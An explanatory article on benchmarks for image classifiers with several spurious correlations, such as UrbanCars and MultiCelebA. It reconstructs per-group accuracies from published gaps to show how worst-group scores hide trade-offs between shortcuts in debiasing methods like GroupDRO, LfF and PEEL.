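| Background | ImageNet-9, "Mixed-Rand": objects on backgrounds from a random class | "Mixed-Same": objects on backgrounds from their own class, nine classes |

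ImageNet-9 has further versions, which Sarridis and colleagues also use. Some show only the background, with the object blacked out or painted over, and are used to measure how often a classifier can answer correctly from the background alone. Another shows only the object on black.

Each comparison measures the gap for one cue. The gaps are hard to rank because the comparisons use different numbers of classes and start from different accuracies. None of the sets deliberately makes two cues misleading in the same image, so there is no CC group. The classifier from the earlier example, which follows the majority of three cues, would pass every test that changes a single cue but fail when two cues are misleading at once. Printing the watermark on the Mixed-Rand images would create a rough CC group, but Li, Evtimov and colleagues report the gaps separately.

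### Every test image in every version

In *Peel, Don't Whack* (November 2026), Alavi solved the problem of small test groups by building two datasets with the bias attributes drawn onto the images.

Waterbirds-2S extends Waterbirds with a second attribute, a semi-transparent "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark. The smaller class contains about 21% of the images.

The second dataset has 4,000 training photographs each of cats and dogs, taken from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images. A program adds a patch in one corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint striped pattern called a grating. Each of these additions has two variants, and the variant agrees with the class in 95% of the training images.

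A program adds the attributes, so it can produce any combination for any image. Each of the 2,000 cat and dog test images appears in all 16 versions, so every group has 2,000 images and shows the same animals. A difference in accuracy between two groups therefore cannot arise because one contains harder photographs. In UrbanCars and MultiCelebA, each test image belongs to only one group, so one group could contain harder photographs than another.

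In the training set, the chance that all four attributes conflict in an image is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about one in 160,000. With only 8,000 training images, that group is almost certainly empty. Even a group with three particular conflicts and one agreement has only about one image. A debiasing method that gives extra weight to rare groups therefore has almost no images from these groups to weight.

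The best possible score is also lower than on the other datasets. Cats and dogs are hard to tell apart at this size, and Alavi estimates that a network trained from scratch on these images can reach only about 73% accuracy using the animal alone. A CC accuracy of 70% would therefore be close to the best possible here, although it would be a poor result on Waterbirds-2S.

Alavi also made a version with eight attributes and 256 groups, again with all 2,000 test images in each group. The four additions together cover 7.2% of the image. Alavi tried six visibility settings for them because the network did not use some of them when they were too faint.

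### Pasted or natural images?

With assembled images, researchers can set each correlation separately, keep the attributes independent and change one attribute without altering the rest of the image. However, the images look unlike real photographs. In UrbanCars, the car is always in the centre and takes up half the width, and the cow or stop sign is always to its right, whatever the perspective of the scene. A model may detect such an object more easily than one in an ordinary street photograph, and a debiasing method may suppress it more easily because it always appears in the same place. Good results on UrbanCars may therefore not carry over to photographs in which the cues overlap.

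Natural images avoid this problem, but their attributes tend to occur together. The selection for MultiCelebA makes gender and age independent within each class, but it does not control for makeup, hair length or other features correlated with them. Li and colleagues found that a gender classifier trained on CelebA was less confident that a woman was female in photographs that showed less of her hair. A low score on faces whose gender conflicts with the spurious correlation may reflect reliance on hair, or on several such features together.

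Bundling also makes it hard to change one attribute alone. Alavi used an image generator to change the apparent gender of CelebA faces in a task where hair colour was the class. According to an automated check, 11 of 33 edits also changed the hair colour or made the face look like a different person. By contrast, Alavi could swap the background exactly on assembled images.

Some natural attributes occur together so often that few images show one without the other. Li and colleagues tested gender classifiers for reliance on two such attributes, lipstick and heavy makeup. They reported results for each attribute separately, so their figures do not show accuracy when both conflict with the usual pattern. Similarly, *VB-Mitigator* includes a benchmark made from UTKFace that correlates gender with either race or age, one at a time, although UTKFace has labels for gender, age and ethnicity. More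 datasets could be broken down by two attributes than currently are. *Sebra* (2025) does so with CelebA, grouping the faces by several bias attributes.

Labels on natural images also depend on human judgement. Li and colleagues note that "gender" in their work means gender as perceived from the image, and whether cheekbones are high or a person looks young is a matter of opinion. The smallest MultiCelebA group has only 40 training faces, so a few doubtful labels could change what the group represents. In an assembled dataset, the attribute labels are reliable because the program chose the attributes, but the class labels can still be wrong, as with the Aston Martin.

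In both kinds of dataset, the makers selected or adjusted the attributes so that ordinary training would pick them up. Kim and colleagues checked that a network preferred gender and age; Li, Evtimov and colleagues chose the watermark text with the larger effect; and Alavi made the faint marks more visible. This makes the datasets useful for comparing models, but a large gap on any of them doesn't show how strongly classifiers rely on such features in everyday use.

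## What does a single worst-group score hide?

On UrbanCars, a developer can compute accuracy for every combination of background and object, but many papers publish only the lowest figure. For example, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) uses CelebA and UrbanCars to test models that match pictures with written descriptions. It measures robustness by worst-group accuracy, which on UrbanCars is the lowest of eight accuracies.

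Li, Evtimov and colleagues argued when they introduced UrbanCars that worst-group accuracy captures performance on multiple shortcuts poorly, because it covers only the groups in which both the background and the object are uncommon. A model could become much less accurate on cars with a common background and an uncommon object, and the score would stay the same as long as accuracy was even lower when both were uncommon.

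This describes ordinary training well, where those groups have the lowest accuracy by a wide margin. It is not true by definition, because the worst-group score comes from whichever group is lowest and some debiasing methods change which group that is, but the main point holds either way.

### Three gaps in place of one minimum

Li, Evtimov and colleagues proposed three gaps instead. Each one is the accuracy in a conflicting group minus in-distribution accuracy, written ID below. With the background as the first letter and the object as the second, they are:

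- background gap = A_CG − ID
- object gap = A_GC − ID
- combined gap = A_CC − ID

An urban car beside a fire hydrant on a forest road belongs to CG, one beside a cow in an alley belongs to GC, and one beside a cow on a forest road belongs to CC.

The paper prints ID and the three gaps but not the four accuracies, so its results cannot be compared directly with the breakdowns for other datasets. The accuracies are easy to recover. Adding ID to each gap gives CG, GC and CC. GG then follows from the definition of ID, which weights the groups by their shares of the training set:

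ID = 0.9025 × A_GG + 0.0475 × A_GC + 0.0475 × A_CG + 0.0025 × A_CC

Solving for GG gives

A_GG = (ID − 0.0475 × A_CG − 0.0475 × A_GC − 0.0025 × A_CC) / 0.9025

One of the ERM models in the paper has an ID of 97.8% and gaps of −14.6, −11.3 and −68.5 points. Its accuracy is therefore 83.2% in CG, 86.5% in GC and 29.3% in CC, and

A_GG = (97.8 − 3.95 − 4.11 − 0.07) / 0.9025 = 99.4%

The mean of the four, the Unbiased average, is 74.6%.

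All the UrbanCars group accuracies and averages in this section are calculated this way from the published gaps. Rounding in the published figures can shift them by about a tenth of a point. Each of the four groups combines urban and country cars, but worst-group accuracy separates the two classes, so it can be no higher than the lowest of the four group accuracies.

### Methods that know about one attribute

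Datasets outside benchmarks rarely have labels for every bias attribute. To imitate this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues gave several debiasing methods labels for only the background or only the object. The methods used these labels in training, and the researchers also used them to select the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation images. With background labels alone, that score covered four groups, defined by car type and background. ERM does not train on attribute labels, but its results vary slightly with the labels used to select the checkpoint.

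The comparison covers four methods. GroupDRO trains on the group with the highest loss, and DFR retrains only the last layer. SUBG discards training images until every group is the same size as the smallest one. Domain-independent training (DI) gives each attribute value its own last layer on top of shared features. The table shows accuracies calculated from published gaps, which are averages over six training runs.

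| Labels | Method | GG | GC | CG | CC | Unbiased average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | ERM | 99.4 | 86.5 | 83.2 | 29.3 | 74.6 |
| Background | GroupDRO | 97.8 | 69.1 | 91.8 | 39.5 | 74.5 |
| Background | DI | 96.1 | 67.7 | 96.9 | 69.5 | 82.5 |
| Background | SUBG | 94.5 | 56.2 | 93.9 | 56.8 | 75.4 |
| Background | DFR | 98.8 | 83.8 | 87.6 | 38.5 | 77.2 |
| Object | ERM | 99.2 | 86.6 | 82.2 | 28.8 | 74.2 |
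| Object | GroupDRO | 97.5 | 95.2 | 64.3 | 40.8 | 74.5 |
| Object | DI | 96.1 | 97.0 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| Object | SUBG | 96.3 | 95.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 63.9 |
| Object | DFR | 99.0 | 88.8 | 78.3 | 32.5 | 74.7 |

With background labels, GroupDRO raises the lowest group accuracy from 29.3% to 39.5%. A paper that reported only this score would show a ten-point improvement, but accuracy on cars with a usual background and an unusual object falls from 86.5% to 69.1%, more than doubling the error rate. Such images are 19 times as common in the training data as images in which both the background and the object are unusual. The object gap widens from −11.3 to −26.9 points.

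The Unbiased average also hides the loss. GroupDRO gains 8.6 points in CG and 10.2 in CC, but loses 17.4 in GC and 1.6 in GG. These changes almost cancel out, so the average stays at about 74.6%. Only the separate accuracies show that the model improved with unusual backgrounds and got worse with unusual objects.

How much the object's effect grows depends on the measure. The object gap more than doubles, but it covers only images with a usual background. The difference of means used earlier for MultiCelebA compares all images with a usual object to all images with an unusual one, giving both kinds of background equal weight. By that measure, the effect of the object grows from 33.4 points for ERM to 40.5 for GroupDRO, while the effect of the background falls from 36.7 to 17.8. When the background is unusual, changing the object from usual to unusual lowers accuracy by about the same amount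 for both models (52.3 points for GroupDRO and 53.9 for ERM), so the increase comes entirely from images with a usual background.

The other methods follow the same pattern. In all eight cases, the gap for the labelled attribute improves, the gap for the other attribute gets worse, and the lowest of the four accuracies rises. The overall effect varies widely. DI with background labels loses nearly 19 points in GC but gains 40 in CC, and its average rises by eight points. SUBG with object labels raises the lowest accuracy from 28.8% to 30.7%, a slight improvement if judged by that group alone, but accuracy on images with only an unusual background falls from 82.2% to 32.9% and the average drops by more than ten points.

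### One colour replaced by another

Multi-Color MNIST provides a more extreme case. LfF, the method that Nam and colleagues proposed in *Learning from Failure*, trains one network to rely on shortcuts and uses its errors to train a second network that should avoid them. Kim and colleagues list the second network's accuracy as 99.6% in GG, 4.7% in GC, 98.6% in CG and 5.1% in CC, where the left colour comes first. The effect of each colour is then

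left: (99.6 + 4.7) / 2 − (98.6 + 5.1) / 2 = 52.15 − 51.85 = 0.3 points

right: (99.6 + 98.6) / 2 − (4.7 + 5.1) / 2 = 99.1 − 4.9 = 94.2 points

A classifier that used only the right colour would score 100%, 0%, 100% and 0%, and LfF is within about five points of those scores in every group. LfF no longer relies on the left colour, but it has hardly learned to recognise the digits.

Kim and colleagues took the LfF figures from the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues but printed them beside a different ERM result from the one in that paper, so how LfF compares with ERM depends on which baseline is used.

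| Model | GG | GC | CG | CC | Effect of left colour | Effect of right colour | Unbiased average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Kim and colleagues | 100.0 | 96.5 | 79.5 | 20.8 | 48.1 | 31.1 | 74.2 |
| ERM, Li and colleagues | 100.0 | 97.1 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 82.2 | 12.6 | 57.4 |
| LfF | 99.6 | 4.7 | 98.6 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 94.2 | 52.0 |

LfF replaced a classifier that relied mostly on the left colour with one that relied almost entirely on the right. The lowest accuracy hides this change, since it moves only from 5.2% for ERM in the same 2022 paper to 4.7% for LfF. Compared with the ERM result in the 2024 paper, the lowest accuracy falls by 16 points, which shows that something went wrong but not that the left-colour shortcut has disappeared.

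### Checking one attribute at a time

Suppose a developer knows about the left colour but not the right one, and tests LfF on new images in which the right colour still matches the digit 95% of the time, as in training. Accuracy would be 94.9% when the left colour matches the digit and 93.9% when it conflicts, so the developer would conclude that the method had worked almost perfectly. If the test images were balanced for the right colour, the two figures would be 52.2% and 51.9%, still almost equal but low enough to warn the developer of a problem.

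The same problem affects ordinary models. Take the ERM model that Li, Evtimov and colleagues selected using both sets of labels, which scores 82.3% in CG and 28.4% in CC. Its accuracy on all images with an unusual background depends on how many of them also have an unusual object:

objects as in training: 0.95 × 82.3 + 0.05 × 28.4 = 79.6%

objects balanced: 0.50 × 82.3 + 0.50 × 28.4 = 55.4%

Both figures are correct, but for different test sets. The choice of test set also changes the apparent effect of the background, measured as the drop in accuracy from usual to unusual backgrounds, from 19 points to 37. A developer who has not labelled the objects cannot tell which of these test sets their own is closer to. An ordinary random test set usually resembles the training data, so it tends to give the milder result.

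The GroupDRO model trained with background labels would also pass a test of backgrounds alone. When objects appear as often as in training, its accuracy on unusual backgrounds is 89.2%, up from 80.5% for ERM. But it would fail a test of objects alone. When backgrounds appear as often as in training, its accuracy on unusual objects is 67.6%, down from 83.6% for ERM.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, ran an audit of this kind on real photographs. They trained a network to classify CelebA faces as blond or not blond. For each of seven possible bias attributes, they then sorted the test faces into four groups by hair colour and that attribute alone. They also tested a GroupDRO model given gender labels. The table shows the lowest of the four group accuracies for each attribute. The middle column describes ERM's lowest-accuracy group, which is not always the same as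 GroupDRO's.

| Attribute | Lowest group for ERM | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Blond men | 50.2 | 88.5 |
| Beard | Blond, with a beard | 37.5 | 85.9 |
| Heavy makeup | Not blond, with heavy makeup | 79.6 | 89.4 |
| Lipstick | Not blond, with lipstick | 79.4 | 89.6 |
| Age | Not blond, young | 87.5 | 84.5 |
| Pale skin | Not blond, pale | 83.5 | 87.5 |
| Nose size | Not blond, without a big nose | 85.8 | 89.2 |

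Almost all bearded people in CelebA are men, which makes it harder to rank beards and gender as shortcuts from separate rows of the table, where beards seem the strongest and gender second. Le and colleagues note that the two attributes are strongly correlated, and use this to explain why GroupDRO, trained with gender labels, also improved accuracy for the beard groups.

The figures let us roughly separate the effects of gender and beards. The ERM model correctly classifies 143 of the 285 blond men in the test set and 24 of the 64 blond people with beards. If all 64 are men, it correctly classifies 119 of the 221 blond men without beards, or 54%, so accuracy is about 16 points lower for blond men with beards. The separate audit shows a 59-point difference between blond people with beards (37.5%) and those without (96.7%), but most of that difference is due to gender, because the beardless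 group consists largely of women.

The makeup and lipstick rows probably overlap with gender in the same way. Among people who are not blond, ERM's accuracy is 78.5% on women, 79.6% on those who wear heavy makeup, and 79.4% on those who wear lipstick. These groups likely contain many of the same faces. The audit cannot establish whether the model responds to makeup, lipstick, or some other feature that women in the dataset share.

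Separate audits are still much better than checking gender alone, which would have missed the decline in the age row. GroupDRO raised the lowest accuracy for every attribute except age, where it fell by three points. Averaged over five runs, it fell similarly, from 88.2% to 85.7%, and the paper's own method, which uses no attribute labels, reached only 82.0%. The paper nevertheless states that both methods increased worst-group accuracy "for all groups".

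A full breakdown by all seven attributes would need 128 pooled groups, or 256 with the classes kept apart. The test set has only 64 blond bearded faces, so most of the groups for such faces would be empty or nearly empty. Breaking the results down by two attributes at a time is more realistic, and for beard and gender it would have replaced the estimate above with a direct measurement.

### Small gaps can accompany low accuracy

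Gaps can also mislead, because a classifier that guesses at random scores 50% in every group and so has gaps of zero. The UrbanCars results include a milder case among the methods with labels for both attributes.

| Method | ID | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Lowest of the four groups | Unbiased average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 | 28.4 | 74.1 |
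| GroupDRO | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 | 75.2 | 84.1 |
| DI | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 | 86.8 | 88.3 |
| SUBG | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 | 64.8 | 68.3 |
| DFR | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 | 44.5 | 74.3 |

SUBG is the second-best method in the table by its gaps. But its Unbiased average is 68.3%, almost six points below ERM's, and it misclassifies more than a quarter of the images even when both attributes have their usual values. It probably has too little training data. The smallest of the eight class-by-attribute groups has ten images, so SUBG keeps ten from each group, or 80 of the 8,000. With labels for only one attribute, the smallest group has 200 images and SUBG keeps 800, which helps explain why its in-distribution accuracy is above 92% in those runs.

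DI also has small gaps, but its accuracy is between 86.8% and 89.4% in every group. The two methods' gaps differ by only a few points, while their Unbiased averages differ by 20.

A model can have a positive object gap even when it does worse with unusual objects. SUBG with object labels has an object gap of +2.5 points, but its accuracy is 0.7 points lower in GC than in GG, which differs only in the object. The gap is positive because it is measured against in-distribution accuracy, which includes the model's many errors on unusual backgrounds.

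Le and colleagues use another measure with a similar problem, the "unbiased accuracy gap", which can be small even when group accuracies differ widely. It is the difference between accuracy on the ordinary test set and accuracy on a balanced one. They add it because, they argue, worst-group accuracy and average accuracy together cannot show whether a model treats all groups equally, since large groups dominate the average. They take a small gap as a sign of equal treatment. For lipstick, ERM's gap is only 0.9 points because the ordinary and balanced averages happen to be close, but the four group accuracies in their detailed results run from 79.4% to 99.1%.

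For UrbanCars, Kim and colleagues report only in-distribution accuracy, CC accuracy and the difference between them. Their method scores 91.8% and 87.6% on the first two, and they stress its lead in CC over the other methods that use attribute labels. The comparison covers only methods with an identical network structure and leaves out DI, whose CC accuracy in the earlier paper is 89.4%. Readers can also infer little about GC and CG from the two accuracies. If accuracy in GG were 100%, those two groups could average as little as 14% without changing either figure. Such a low average is very unlikely for a model that does so well in CC, but the published results don't rule it out.

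### What worst-group accuracy does well

Worst-group accuracy is still a useful measure because gains in other groups cannot offset a loss in the lowest group. In the Unbiased average, a ten-point gain in GG makes up for a ten-point loss in CC. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy as its training goal for a related reason, to ensure that performance on minority groups counts.

ERM has a higher Unbiased average than SUBG, but it correctly classifies only 28.4% of the cars for which both attributes conflict, well below the accuracy of guessing. SUBG correctly classifies 64.8% of them, so it is clearly better for someone whose pictures are mostly of that kind.

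A classifier with high worst-group accuracy can still lose accuracy when the mix of images within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by changing the mix within the minority group. The worst-group accuracy of PDE, a competing method, dropped by about 34.7%, although PDE had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data.

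Worst-group accuracy alone can also answer some questions about two attributes. In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers with pairs of images that differed only in something irrelevant. On UrbanCars, they used pairs with different backgrounds, pairs with different objects, or both kinds together. Worst-group accuracy was highest with both, which shows that the combination helped the worst-off group more than either kind alone. It does not show which attribute causes the remaining errors.

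Alavi gives a theoretical reason to keep using worst-group accuracy. In a simplified linear model, it never falls as training removes more shortcuts, even when accuracy in individual groups falls.

The higher the worst-group accuracy, the less the other groups' accuracies can vary. When the lowest of the four accuracies is 28.4%, as for ERM, the other three could be anywhere above that. When it is 86.8%, as for DI with both sets of labels, every group is within 13.2 points of a perfect score. A high minimum rules out large losses only for the attributes that define the groups. The GroupDRO model trained with background labels correctly classifies 65.7% of images with an unusual background when the objects are balanced, but only 39.5% of those that also have an unusual object.

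## What have the breakdowns shown about ordinary training and debiasing methods?

The debiasing methods compared so far on UrbanCars used labels for the background, the object or both in training. Few real datasets have such labels, so other methods are designed to train without them. In 2023, Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested ten existing methods of this kind and added one of their own. Seven of the ten produced a wider background gap or a wider object gap than ERM did.

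### UrbanCars without attribute labels, 2023

The table compares ERM with seven of these methods.

- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area.
- JTT and EIIL both start from a briefly trained ERM model. JTT gives extra weight to the images that this model gets wrong, and EIIL uses the model's answers to divide the training set into two artificial groups. The table gives results for an early model that had seen the training data once or twice.
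- SD penalizes large output values.
- CF+F edits the suspected cues in the training images.
- Last Layer Ensemble is the researchers' own method.

The last two columns are calculated from the published gaps, as before.

| Method | ID | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | CC | Unbiased average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 | 28.4 | 74.1 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 | 10.1 | 63.2 |
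| LfF | 97.2 | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 | 34.0 | 74.3 |
| JTT, once | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 | 55.8 | 80.8 |
| JTT, twice | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 | 42.5 | 74.8 |
| EIIL, once | 95.5 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 | 50.6 | 77.5 |
| EIIL, twice | 95.5 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 | 45.9 | 76.4 |
| SD | 97.3 | −15.0 | −3.6 | −36.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| CF+F | 96.8 | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 | 77.4 | 88.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 | 90.8 | 94.1 |

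CutMix, a common way to raise ordinary accuracy, tripled the background gap here but more than halved the object gap. Its in-distribution accuracy was only one point below ERM's, so an ordinary test would hardly have shown these changes.

JTT and EIIL widen different gaps depending on how long the early model trains. After one pass through the data, they widen the object gap, and after two passes, the background gap, because ERM learns the background first and the object later. A developer without labels could not tell which gap had widened.

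Some of the seven cases are much weaker than others. CF+F counts as one of the seven because its background gap widened from −15.3 to −16.0, yet it raised accuracy in CC from 28.4% to 77.4%. Cutout and AugMix also widened a gap by less than one point, and the published table does not show how much results vary between runs. The evidence is strong for CutMix and EIIL, which lost more than ten points.

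None of these methods worked entirely without labels, either. The researchers decided when to stop each training run using worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires labels for both the background and the object.

### How Last Layer Ensemble works

Last Layer Ensemble requires specifying which kinds of cue are spurious, but it needs no attribute labels for the training images. For each cue, a program makes altered copies of the training images. On UrbanCars, it swaps backgrounds and objects between the two classes. The network has one shared body that turns an image into features, followed by several last layers. Each last layer trains on only one kind of image: those with altered backgrounds, those with altered objects, or the originals. An additional classifier learns to recognize the kind of alteration, and at test time its estimate determines how much each last layer contributes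 to the answer.

The researchers kept the last layers separate because one alteration can interfere with another. On ImageNet, for example, changing a picture's texture can make a watermark stand out more. When they replaced the weighting with a plain mean of the last layers, the ImageNet watermark gap widened from −6.2 to −17.8 points.

With this method, all three UrbanCars gaps are under six points. But the method had an advantage on this benchmark. UrbanCars images, unlike ordinary photographs, are assembled from separate parts, so a program can swap exactly the two cues that the benchmark tests.

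### The same benchmark in November 2026

Alavi ran a new comparison on UrbanCars, with three training runs per method.

| Method | ID | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | CC | Unbiased average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5 | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 37.1 | 78.8 |
| EIIL | 98.0 | −7.2 | −10.1 | −55.9 | 42.1 | 80.0 |
| JTT | 92.2 | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 | 75.7 | 83.9 |
| Sebra | 91.9 | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 | 68.7 | 81.7 |
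| GroupDRO, both labels | 95.0 | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| DFR, both labels | 94.2 | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.6 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3 | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 91.4 | 92.1 |
| PEEL | 97.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 97.8 | 96.8 |

Ordinary training still fails when both cues conflict. The 37.1% in CC also averages over a large difference between the classes. ERM's worst-group accuracy is 20.0%, so if that group is one of the two in CC, accuracy in the other is about 54%.

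ERM's background gap is little more than half its 2023 size and is now smaller than the object gap. Several things changed between the two studies. Alavi rebuilt the dataset with the published code, but took the car outlines from a different version of the same program and stored the images without compression. Alavi also trained every method with the same settings for 100 passes through the data. For ERM, Alavi kept the model from the last pass, whereas the 2023 team kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. The 2023 team's choice should have favoured their model, but the 2026 model does better in CC, so the cause is probably the training settings or the images, though no experiment has tested them separately.

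It is uncertain whether ERM relies more on the background or the object. In 2026, the object gap is slightly larger, but swapping the background changed 22.9% of the model's answers, while swapping the object changed 18.0%.

The trade-off recurred for JTT, whose background gap nearly closed while its object gap is 6.3 points wider than ERM's. This result is only suggestive, because the standard deviation over three runs is 4.7 points. Sebra, which ranks training images by how strongly they show the spurious cues, has a similar pattern but a larger standard deviation (8.0 points). EIIL's object gap was 24.7 points wide in 2023 but is now the same as ERM's. Whether a trade-off occurs, and how large it is, therefore depends on the training recipe.

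DFR's results changed most. With both labels, its accuracy in CC was only 44.5% in 2023 but 90.6% in 2026. Kim and colleagues list the 2023 result under the version of DFR that retrains the last layer on training images, where the smallest of the eight groups has ten images. For the 2026 result, Alavi retrained the layer on validation images, which are balanced, with 125 per group. Having more images of rare combinations is a likely reason for the improvement.

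ShortcutProbe may have benefited from the same images. It searches the features of a trained ERM model for directions that act as shortcuts, then retrains the last layer to rely on them less. It needs only class labels for its held-out images, but on UrbanCars those images are free of both correlations. On Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures, Alavi had to hold out part of the training set, which kept its correlations, and ShortcutProbe did no better than ERM. But it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 44.8% to 82.4%, so balanced images cannot fully explain its gains.

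PEEL, Alavi's own method, has the smallest gaps. It tries out edits, such as a new background, and keeps those that shift the model's score more than harmless edits such as mirroring the image. After a check that the edits leave the car intact, it trains a new model on edited images. Like Last Layer Ensemble, it could swap the benchmark's own backgrounds and objects exactly. When a variant of the method had to make the edits with an image generator, worst-group accuracy fell from 94.1% to 72.0% and ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% over three runs. Many of the generated edits failed to change the background. The 72.0% figure is still far above ERM's 20.0%, and it is probably closer to what a developer could expect on ordinary photographs.

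### MultiCelebA: which methods work on real faces?

Kim and colleagues published all four group accuracies for MultiCelebA in 2024, so these accuracies do not have to be reconstructed. The next table gives the means of three runs. As before, the effect of each attribute is the mean accuracy on groups where the attribute is guiding minus the mean accuracy on groups where it is conflicting. The averages for ERM and JTT are recalculated from the group accuracies because the published averages do not match them.

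| Method | GG | GC | CG | CC | Effect of gender | Effect of age | Unbiased average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.2 | 89.2 | 58.2 | 19.0 | 55.1 | 24.1 | 66.2 |
| LfF | 79.8 | 71.7 | 80.2 | 71.5 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 75.8 |
| JTT | 76.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 51.9 | 10.0 | 14.3 | 63.5 |
| DFR | 91.3 | 83.6 | 46.7 | 28.5 | 49.9 | 13.0 | 62.5 |
| GroupDRO | 81.2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 74.6 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 78.4 |
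| LISA | 82.8 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 80.9 |
| Upweighting | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 78.7 | −0.7 | 1.0 | 79.4 |
| Proposed method | 82.4 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 1.6 | −1.8 | 82.9 |

LfF and JTT used no attribute labels in training. LfF removed the effect of gender almost completely and cut the effect of age to about a third. This was much better than its result on Multi-Color MNIST, where it switched from relying on one colour to relying on the other. JTT reduced both effects but lost a lot of accuracy in GG.

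The remaining methods used labels for both attributes. GroupDRO and LISA, which blends pairs of training images chosen by class and attribute, nearly eliminated the effect of age but left a gender effect of four to six points. Upweighting is much simpler, yet its accuracy in CC is second only to that of the proposed method. However, it leads LISA there by only 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and LISA has the higher average. The specialized methods therefore seem to have had no clear advantage over plain upweighting.

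Kim and colleagues write that DFR scores below ERM in both CG and CC. Their table shows this for CG, but in CC DFR scores 28.5% and ERM 19.0%. The sentence may be left over from the 2023 workshop version, where it would have been correct because ERM scored 30.3% in CC. Kim and colleagues conclude that the features learned by ERM are not good enough when there are several biases. The UrbanCars rerun is a reason to doubt this, since DFR worked well there on ERM features once it had enough balanced images. On MultiCelebA, DFR retrained on the training set, which has only 150 CC faces.

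All the methods that do well in CC lose accuracy in GG. The proposed method scores about 16 points lower than ERM in GG, and its in-distribution accuracy is 84.3%, compared with 97.0% for ERM. ERM would make far fewer mistakes if it were used on faces with the same mix of groups as the training set.

*BiasEdit* (May 2026), a more recent paper on faces, reports less detail. It uses a version of CelebA in which the class is smiling and the bias attributes are again gender and age. Its method raises worst-group accuracy from ERM's 46.9% to 63.4%, while none of the seven other methods in the comparison exceeds 53.8%. In-distribution accuracy is almost unchanged, at 96.5% against 96.6% for ERM.

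*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* uses photographs of everyday scenes in which the class is the person's gender and the bias attributes are sports equipment and kitchen objects. Its method scores 83.9% on images that conflict with the sports correlation and 82.4% on those that conflict with the kitchen correlation. The paper reports the two attributes separately, so it gives no figure for images that conflict with both.

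### A third attribute without labels

Kim and colleagues tested the same models on the three-attribute version of MultiCelebA, which adds whether the mouth is slightly open. The models had been trained without labels for the mouth. The new hardest group, CCC, contains faces where all three attributes conflict.

| Method | CC, two attributes | CCC, three attributes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
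| ERM | 19.0 | 11.1 | −7.9 |
| LfF | 71.5 | 60.1 | −11.4 |
| GroupDRO | 74.6 | 61.4 | −13.2 |
| LISA | 77.6 | 63.1 | −14.5 |
| Upweighting | 78.7 | 63.4 | −15.3 |
| SUBG | 78.0 | 65.8 | −12.2 |
| Proposed method | 82.6 | 70.0 | −12.6 |

The proposed method is still the most accurate, and Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that it scales to more than two biases. But it loses 12.6 points, about as much as SUBG and GroupDRO do. Its lead in CCC therefore seems to come mostly from handling the two labelled attributes, and there is little sign that it protects against the third any better than those methods do.

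The 82.6% in CC was an average over open and closed mouths. Splitting the group by mouth revealed a weakness that the two-attribute test did not show. It is unclear how much of the loss is due to a shortcut, since the mouth may be relevant evidence about the cheekbones.

### Training on the same four groups

The proposed method uses GG, GC, CG and CC in training as well as in testing. It computes the average loss in each group and trains the model on a weighted sum:

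total loss = w_GG × L_GG + w_GC × L_GC + w_CG × L_CG + w_CC × L_CC

The weights are positive and sum to one. If the model starts to use a shortcut, the loss falls in the groups where that shortcut works and rises in the others. To measure this conflict, the method computes each group's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model would raise that group's loss fastest. At regular intervals, it adjusts the weights to bring the weighted sum of the gradients closer to zero, the point at which no small change can improve all the groups at once.

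In practice, the weight of CC rises during training, while GroupDRO's weights for the CC faces fall. GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with a high training loss, and the loss on the few CC faces is soon low because the network memorizes them.

Kim and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributes. With fixed, equal weights, the Unbiased average was 79.2%. Adjusting the weights by the gradients alone raised it to 82.3%, and the full method reached 82.9%. Most of the gain comes from the gradient-based weighting, an existing technique from research on training for several goals at once.

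The researchers also varied the groups. The average fell from 82.9% with the four pooled groups to 79.2% with the eight class-by-attribute groups, and to 78.6% with groups defined by gender and age alone. However, the pooled groups are not better for training in general. When the researchers used them with GroupDRO, its average barely changed (from 78.4% to 78.8%), while SUBG's fell from 77.7% to 73.3%, with a drop of 11 points in CC. This may be because equalizing the pooled groups leaves the imbalance between high and low cheekbones inside each one.

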